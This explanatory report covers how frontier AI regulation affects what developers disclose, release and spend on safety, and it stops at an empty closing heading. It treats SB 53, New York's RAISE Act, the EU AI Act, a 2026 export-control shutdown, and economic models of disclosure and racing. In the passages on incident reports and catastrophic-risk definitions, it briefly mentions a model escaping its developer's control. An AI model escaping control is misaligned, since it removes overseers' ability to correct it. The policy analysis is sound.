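# How regulation shapes what frontier AI companies disclose, release and spend on safety

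## Which company decisions are at issue, and what counts as an effect of regulation?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, government orders and official codes that apply to companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Almost all of it is less than four years old. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Union has the AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice that gives developers one way to comply with it. In China, providers submit public AI services to the internet regulator before launch. The US federal government has no licensing law for AI, but in June 2026 an export-control order led the American company Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers. It is easy to look up what such rules require, but much harder to tell whether a company would have acted differently without them.

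### The models and the companies

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models at a given time. Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many purposes. The examples the report gave in March 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, are now well behind the most capable models.

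Few firms can afford to be frontier developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and the food-delivery company Meituan also build models. Europe's main developer is the French start-up Mistral, which many regard as the continent's strongest challenger, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*.

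American AI companies are ahead of Chinese ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Leading American models are mostly closed, so customers can reach them only through the developer's own service. Many Chinese models have open weights, as Mistral's do, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. This difference matters to regulators because a company can switch off a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

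### Disclosure, release and safety investment

Companies disclose different things to different audiences. The public usually gets a model report (companies often call it a system card), which describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Regulators may get private periodic reports, which developers owe under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Outside testers may get the model itself. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, test models before release since 2024. A company can disclose more to one audience and less to another, so a claim that "transparency" rose or fell should specify the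 audience.

Release covers when and in which countries a model comes out, who gets access, and whether its weights are open or closed. For example, Mistral unveiled Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and set its public, open-weight release for October 27. CNA reported that, between those dates, cybersecurity experts and government authorities were to test a version with fewer safety restrictions.

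Safety investment means the staff, computing power, money and release time that a company devotes to reducing harm from its models. Outsiders rarely see how much a company invests and have to infer it from the safety measures that result. For example, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies added safeguards before releasing new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

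### Frameworks, reports and thresholds

A company bases such a decision on its safety framework, a standing document in which it names a dangerous ability, explains how it will test for it, and states what it will do if a model has it. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Such a model must have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and it must have safeguards even during development.

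*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve of these documents. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Four of the twelve therefore name no circumstances in which the company would stop development.

A model report applies the general framework to one model. A developer files an incident report to notify an authority that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped the developer's control.

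Lawmakers have to decide which models such duties cover before anyone knows what the models can do. They mostly use a threshold for training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The EU's threshold is 10^25 and California's is 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is a poor proxy and getting worse. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performs better when it uses more compute to answer a question, and training compute doesn't include this. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It is also open to dispute whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute used in a training run that failed and had to restart. A developer near the threshold has a reason to choose the answer that keeps its model below it, and that choice would also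 be an effect of regulation, though an unintended one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies by their size or spending. SB 53 partly does this. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards the threshold and reserves the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### From voluntary documents to the Seoul pledge

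These practices began as voluntary measures. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk. The strongest clause, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

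The pledge carried no penalty, but some of its supporters already saw it as a step towards legislation. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, including all the leading American developers. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none, including Mistral and the Chinese signatories Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhipu had been the only Chinese frontier company to sign at Seoul (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Since all the signatories had made the same promise, something else must explain why only some kept it.

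### Four regulatory tools

A duty to disclose leaves the release decision with the company. But customers, journalists and prosecutors can act on what the company discloses, and the company knows this when it writes. The duty can also make a company's promises enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, but this gives it a reason to promise less.

When a company needs permission before releasing a model, the government controls the release date. The company earns nothing from the model until an official is satisfied, so this tool also raises spending on whatever the official checks. China's filing procedure works this way. Commentators disagree about whether the United States now has something similar. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and *Trump Drew the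 Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, identifies that clause as the most important. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework that followed, which the administration has kept unpublished, is "voluntary" in name only.

Liability and fines apply after the fact. A developer that expects to pay for damage should be willing to spend on precautions up to the amount it expects them to save. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied this logic by requiring developers to take reasonable care and letting the attorney general sue for damages after a catastrophe. The fines in SB 53 are a weaker deterrent. They run up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe, and typical violations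 are failures to publish or report. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so if the law deters, it probably does so mostly through embarrassment and the prospect of further litigation. Sometimes the threat of a lawsuit is enough to delay a release. Gul recounts that ByteDance paused the worldwide rollout of its video generator Seedance after Hollywood studios threatened legal action.

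An export control restricts who may receive a technology, by country or nationality. It can apply to a finished model or to what goes into one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order of 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because American rules reduced its access to advanced chips.

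### Why effects are hard to establish

The hardest problem to overcome is the small number of companies. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of all twelve developers' safety frameworks and checked whether the companies had announced the changes they made. Zhu also tested whether companies that itemise their changes leave fewer of them unannounced than companies that describe a revision in prose. Only eight revisions were usable, five itemised and three in prose. Eight cases can be divided into groups of five and three in only 56 ways, so even the most lopsided result possible would occur by chance about one time in 56. Zhu found a difference of eight percentage points, which could not be distinguished from chance. Searching harder for documents would not have helped much, because the corpus already included nearly all of them.

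The same few companies also answer to several authorities at once. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the document would serve for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". If a paragraph in it changes next year, the cause may be a law in California, New York or the EU. It is also hard to isolate the effect of chip controls on when Chinese companies release models. While the controls tightened, American companies were also making it harder to train a rival model on their models' outputs, and Tom's Hardware treats both as reasons why Chinese developers may be falling behind.

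Changes in model capabilities can also be mistaken for effects of regulation. AI companies added extra safeguards in 2025, and the stated reason was that their models had become good enough at biology to worry them. A simple before-and-after comparison might instead credit the EU's Code of Practice, which was published that year.

Companies also shape the rules that will bind them by lobbying legislators. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's sponsors narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" by dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The remaining requirements were close to what the leading companies already did. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice. High compliance with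 a rule like this is weak evidence that the rule changed what companies do.

The law may still have an effect, though. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning such practices as competition intensifies. If that is right, nobody can observe the effect directly, because it is a decline that didn't happen. The argument is at least plausible, since Zhu found that 75% of the traced changes to frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. But some of those changes were made in 2026, when SB 53 already applied, so the law has not stopped the weakening altogether.

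Some of a law's effect may come before it is in force. According to the review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), staff who work on responsible AI cite both existing and forthcoming laws to win budgets from their managers. A company's visible response to a law may also involve no real change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of an earlier American pledge, points out that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing.

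### What better evidence looks like

One way to start identifying the effects of regulation is to look for changes that can be dated to a particular rule. Anthropic released its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan. In the framework, the company promises to publish a list of changes, with reasons, within thirty days of any material update. Zhu found that this clause follows the statute almost word for word, so the law almost certainly produced it. It is less clear whether the law led to any additional testing, because Anthropic describes much of the framework's content as an evolution of what it had done for years.

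Differences between markets can be stronger evidence of regulation's effect. If a company releases a model in one country and holds it back in another during the same month, neither the model's abilities nor the company's character can explain the gap. But the absence of a difference does not show that regulation had no effect. The June 2026 directive covered only foreign nationals and did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, presumably because it could not sort its customers by nationality within hours. A comparison of American and foreign customers would have found no difference, even though the directive led to the shutdown for both.

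Companies also give reasons for their decisions, but these deserve some suspicion because a company can blame a regulator for a delay that has other causes. A stated reason is more credible when the company acts consistently with it and gives something up by doing so. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day. Two weeks later, according to the analysis firm Stratfor, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted, while saying it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Both companies were turning away paying customers, and OpenAI was acting against its stated preference, so a commercial motive is unlikely. Disclosure laws seldom produce such clear evidence, because they work over years and affect documents that companies were already revising. Good evidence will therefore be easier to find for sudden orders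 than for disclosure duties, regardless of which changes company behavior more in the end.

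## Why would a company disclose, delay a release or pay for safety without a law?

A company may have commercial reasons to be careful even when no law requires it. Accidents cost money, customers may pay more for a product they trust, and a company that refuses to publish test results can look as if it is hiding bad ones. Economists have built formal models of these motives, some of them decades before frontier AI existed. The models can't show what a particular company did, but they give some idea of what companies would do without a law, and so of how much a law could add.

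### Silence as bad news

Suppose five developers have each tested a model for safety, and the scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers will pay one dollar for each point they expect, but they don't know which model has which score. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average and pay $60 for every model. The developers with 80 and 100 can charge more by publishing, so they do. The average among the silent developers then falls to 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, and the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, and customers can work out its score.

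Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that it happens even without competition, when the seller is a monopolist. In its example, a seller offers apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. If he states that a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest quality consistent with his statement, he does best by telling them everything.

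*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold any of his data but may not misreport it. If this argument held for AI, a law against lying would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

Grossman's result requires that sellers can explain a claim, and buyers can check it afterwards, at almost no cost. Sellers must also be unable to lie, and buyers must know that the seller knows the quality. A diamond's weight meets all of these conditions, but most claims about the safety of a frontier model do not.

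The most obvious difficulty is checking what a company discloses. Grossman contrasts the diamond with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim too vague for anyone to verify. A developer's statement that its safeguards are adequate is closer to the doctor's claim. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but they usually can't repeat a test of biological knowledge that the developer ran on a version of the model without safeguards, because they don't have that version.

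Customers also can't tell whether a silent developer got a bad result or never ran the test, so they have no good reason to assume the worst. A developer can therefore hide a bad result by staying silent. This also gives companies a reason to skip tests whose results they might regret, so a disclosure law will achieve more if it requires the testing too.

Long reports cause a different problem. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favorable items. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that anything left out is no better than the weakest item reported, but he doesn't learn the rest of the data. A customer who reads only the summary of a long model report is in much the same position.

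The apple example assumes that buyers care about the quality in question, and this is the condition that matters most. A bank that buys a coding model cares whether the code works, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance that the model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Unravelling may therefore explain why companies volunteer figures on accuracy and reliability, but it gives them little reason to volunteer bad news about catastrophic risks.

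A regulator could take the place of the sceptical buyer, and Milgrom meant his model to cover regulated firms as well as salesmen. If officials can refuse permission for a release and treat every missing result as a bad one, a company should want to show them all its results. But the officials would still need to understand the results and know which tests the company had run.

Grossman also considers products whose quality is hard to describe but whose failures are easy to see, such as cars. Sellers of these products can offer a warranty, and buyers take anything less than full cover as a sign of poor quality. An AI developer could likewise promise to compensate customers when its model fails. But Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the product, whereas a model's failures also depend on how the customer uses it. A warranty to customers also wouldn't protect other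 people, and a company can't credibly promise to cover losses larger than its assets.

### When disclosure helps rivals

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to this kind of model, usually interpreted as the loss to a company when competitors learn something useful. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) calls information proprietary if disclosing it reduces the present value of the company's cash flows. A detailed account of a safety test can easily be proprietary in this sense, since it may reveal what an AI model can do and how its developer got it to do that.

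Suppose publishing costs each of the five developers $25. The developers that scored 80 and 100 still publish, but the other three stay silent. The developer that scored 60 would keep only $35 if it published, whereas customers pay $40 for a silent developer's model when the three lowest scorers all stay silent. If publishing cost $15, it would publish and only the two lowest scorers would stay silent. This illustrates Verrecchia's result that a higher cost of disclosure raises the quality below which companies stay silent.

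*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) also cites a later result by Verrecchia that companies disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Tests for dangerous capabilities are fairly imprecise, which gives companies another reason not to publish the results. Better standard tests might lead companies to publish more even if the law stayed the same.

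A developer's silence doesn't prove that it has the worst possible result, because even a developer with a respectable result may keep quiet if rivals would learn from the disclosure. A law that makes every company publish doesn't remove this disadvantage, but it lets each company learn from the others in return. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid most of the disadvantage, but customers learn nothing from them.

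### Races

The disclosure models take a product's safety as given. But a company also chooses how safe to make its product, and that choice may depend on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

In this model, n teams race to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When µ is large,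 differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth e × s more to it than letting a rival win, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is larger than en. More teams or more enmity therefore makes a disaster more likely.

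Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
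| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Teams take the fewest risks when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the second team is, and if the gap is small it cuts safety to stay ahead. More competitors usually increase the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, for instance, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

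The model's result about information concerns information about capability. It gives some reason to worry about disclosure laws that make developers publish detailed capability results, because a developer can use benchmark scores to judge how close its rivals are. It gives hardly any reason to worry about publishing safety plans, since the teams in the model can already predict how careful their rivals intend to be, which is what they would learn from a safety framework.

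The model also covers only one race, with no customers and no later products. Frontier developers release new models every few months and can survive coming second, so enmity (e) is probably well below 1 for an ordinary release. With two ignorant teams and µ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. The model fits best if companies believe that one release will decide the contest.

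### A worked example

Ordinary competition can also discourage testing. In a simple game with invented numbers, two developers split a $100 million market equally. Proper testing costs a developer $10 million, including the sales it loses while its model waits. Skipping the tests costs it $15 million in expected accidents. If only one developer skips them, it reaches the market sooner and takes $15 million in sales from its rival.

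| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 25, B gets 50 |
| **A skips** | A gets 50, B gets 25 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

If B tests, A gets 50 by skipping testing and 40 by testing. If B skips, A gets 35 by skipping and 25 by testing. A is therefore better off by 10 if it skips, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip and get 35 each, although each would have gotten 40 if both had tested.

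Testing costs 10 and prevents 15 in accident losses, so a developer with no rival to lose sales to would test without a law. The 15 includes only the developer's own losses. If accidents also hurt other people, the case for testing is stronger than the table suggests, but the developer's incentives are the same.

The result reverses if the expected penalty for skipping, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 10. SB 53's maximum fine of 1 per violation is too small even if the authorities catch every offender. A fine of 3% of turnover would be 30 for a developer whose whole business turns over 1,000, which is enough to deter skipping if the chance of detection is better than one in three. Liability could also deter skipping by raising the developer's expected accident costs from 15 to more than 25.

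The penalty has to cover both developers. If it applies only to A, then A tests, B skips testing, and A gets 25 while B gets 50. With no penalty, each would get 35. So a company may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone but oppose the same rule if it leaves out a foreign competitor. Anthropic's argument for SB 53 follows the same logic.

Now suppose the law requires only disclosure, so customers can see which companies skipped testing. This changes the result only if customers act on it. If a company skips testing while its rival tests, it gets 35 plus g, where g is what it gains from the rival. It would get 40 by testing, so it will test only if g is below 5. Disclosure must therefore eliminate more than two thirds of the original gain of 15. That seems possible if customers fear that accidents would harm them, but much less likely if the danger is to strangers.

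Disclosure can also help by letting the developers watch each other. Suppose they play the game again with each new model, and each keeps testing only while the other does. A developer that skips testing gains 10 once and then loses 5 in every later round, because its rival stops testing too. Testing is then the better choice if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. An informal promise like the one companies made at Seoul could then hold without any penalty, but only if a company can tell when a rival has broken it. The promise would also be more likely to fail if a company thought the next model might be the last that mattered.

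### Who pays for safety in the supply chain?

Many of a frontier developer's customers are businesses that build products on its models. They lose money and reputation when a model misbehaves, so they should be willing to pay for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing client firms. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

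The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each client then bargains with the provider over an access fee and, after that, decides how much further safety training to do with its own data. Finally, the clients compete by choosing how much to produce. Accidents become rarer as total safety data grows, but each addition helps less than the one before.

In Tsoy's model, each client has a target for total safety, at which one more piece of data would cost as much as the accidents it prevents. The client adds only enough to make up any shortfall left by the provider's training. Competition raises the target because a client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Clients therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. But very strong competition can reduce spending by shrinking the profits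 that safety would protect.

In the main version of Tsoy's economic model, the provider pays for none of the accidents, but it still has a reason to invest because it can charge more for a safer AI model. However, it bargains over fees after it has spent the money, so it receives only a share of the benefit from its extra training, and the clients keep the rest. Suppose that clients pay flat subscriptions and still do some training of their own. If the provider gets half of the benefit, and the usefulness of its data to clients grows with the square root of the amount, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The clients would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains alone. Fees per token (a small unit of text) give the provider even less reason to invest than subscriptions do.

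However, as long as the clients make up for the provider's underinvestment in safety, the final products are no less safe, but safety costs more because every client has to repeat work the provider could have done once for all of them.

Tsoy then adds a minimum standard. A standard for the clients' finished products has no effect if it is below the target they already have. If it is higher, the clients meet it, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A standard for the provider's model raises the provider's investment, but clients may respond by cutting their own. Total safety never falls, and it rises only if the standard takes the provider past the level the clients would have reached anyway. A moderate standard for the provider can also raise the industry's profits by reducing the repeated work.

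A strict standard, by contrast, uses up the profit from adopting AI, so clients may stop using the model. The provider leaves the market if its fees no longer cover the required training. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement here, with fines large enough that nobody breaks the rule, and the worked example suggests how much this assumption leaves out.

He also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the clients' existing liability to the provider, investment stays the same, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. New liability usually increases investment when training can prevent the accidents. If training mostly can't prevent them, the added cost shrinks the whole business and can reduce spending on safety.

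In Tsoy's extension of the model, adding providers lowers their fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety, provided that clients can't switch easily. Armstrong and colleagues are more pessimistic about competition because in their model the first team to finish wins, while Tsoy's providers get no reward for speed. Whether competition harms safety may depend largely on how much a company gains from an early release.

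Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors, which become predictably rarer with more training data. This is a major limit because clients pay to avoid losses that would fall on them, and most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on others. The model can explain why a provider would train a chatbot not to give bad legal advice, but not why one would delay a release over the risk of biological weapons.

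### Can a weak rule reduce safety?

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less reassuring conclusion about minimum standards. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose technology and a specialist adapts it to a particular use. Before either invests, the two agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can make it safer. Revenue grows in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's costs grow with the square of its own contribution.

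In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost equals the square of its contribution. If the companies split revenue evenly and face no regulation, each contributes 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns a profit of about 0.19.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it had already achieved. The developer can stop contributing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 on its own. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. Safety falls to 0.49. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no standard would. A standard of 0.5 or higher can't have this effect, although one that is too high would drive the specialist out of business.

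Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard of this kind backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They also find that regulation can help both companies. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't have achieved this with an informal promise, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75, and the developer would have regretted its investment. As in the worked example, companies may want a law because it makes their promises to each other credible.

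A weak standard backfires here but not in Tsoy's model. To explain this, Tsoy points to the quadratic costs and the lack of explicit competition and bargaining in the earlier paper. The formulas suggest that two differences between the models explain most of the contrast.

One difference between the two models is how the downstream company responds when the developer does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, without regulation, the downstream specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer did, so a developer that cuts its effort ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A legal minimum weakens this incentive because the specialist has to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, the provider's clients make up the shortfall even without a law, because they aim for a fixed total level of safety, so a weak standard gives the provider no new opportunity to save money.

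The other difference is when the companies settle the price. Laufer and colleagues' developer has already secured its share of the revenue, so it can leave the work to the specialist without losing any of it. Tsoy's provider has yet to negotiate its fee, so if it leaves more work to the clients, access to its model is worth less to them and they pay less.

Real contracts differ, and neither model describes the many small customers who pay a posted price. Regulation seems most likely to backfire where a developer has long-term agreements with a fixed share of revenue and the law regulates only the companies that build on its AI models. SB 53 places its duties on the frontier developers themselves, so this objection has little force against it.

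## What must developers disclose under American state laws and the EU AI Act?

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers through similar laws, which rely mainly on documents the companies publish. The EU AI Act covers more models and requires companies to test them, but companies give most of the detail to a regulator in confidence.

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $20 billion trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOPs in late 2027. It uses the model internally for several months, releases it in the United States and the EU in March 2028, and discovers a serious incident on 1 June. Every duty enacted so far will apply by then, unless legislators change the rules.

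| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| **Training compute** | 10^26 FLOPs | 10^26 FLOPs | 10^26 FLOPs | 10^25 FLOPs |
| **Revenue for full duties** | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | No threshold |
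| **Incident report** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| **If lives are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| **Outside check** | None required | None required | Annual audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

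### Who has to comply

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train, or begin to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOPs. Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same threshold and much of the same wording.

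In all three states, a frontier developer of any size must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. Only "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must provide the framework, the summaries of risk assessments and the quarterly reports. The fines also apply only to large developers, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could break the rules that do apply to it without risking a fine.

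The state laws concern catastrophic risk, which means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model could contribute: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's Code of Practice also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation, according to METR's comparison of the four regimes, updated in July 2026.

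The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOPs within a few years and urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold. California's threshold may also change, because the state's technology department must review it every year from 2027.

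Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, including those below the threshold. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Signatories of the Code keep the documentation for ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

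Article 55 does not specify how a company should do these things, and the Code sets out one way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are also missing from the list.

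A company that doesn't sign the code of practice must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, judges whether it complies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives companies some reason to sign even though the code is formally voluntary.

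### Registration and the safety framework

Before it can operate the model in New York or Illinois, the example company must register by filing a statement that lists its addresses, its contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. It also pays a share of the cost of administering the law. Neither state has to approve the model, and the penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day. New York has opened its registration portal, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's financial regulator, runs the system and publishes a list of registered companies.

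The company must also publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

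The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), is more specific about what a company's framework must contain. The company must define tiers of risk, explain which risks it considers acceptable and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which competitors would be very interested to know.

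The company finalises this framework at least two weeks before release and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. METR notes that the company has to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral has signed the Code, but by December 2025 it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. If one of its models falls under the safety chapter, Mistral may be able to comply by showing its framework only to the AI Office.

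### How a promise becomes binding

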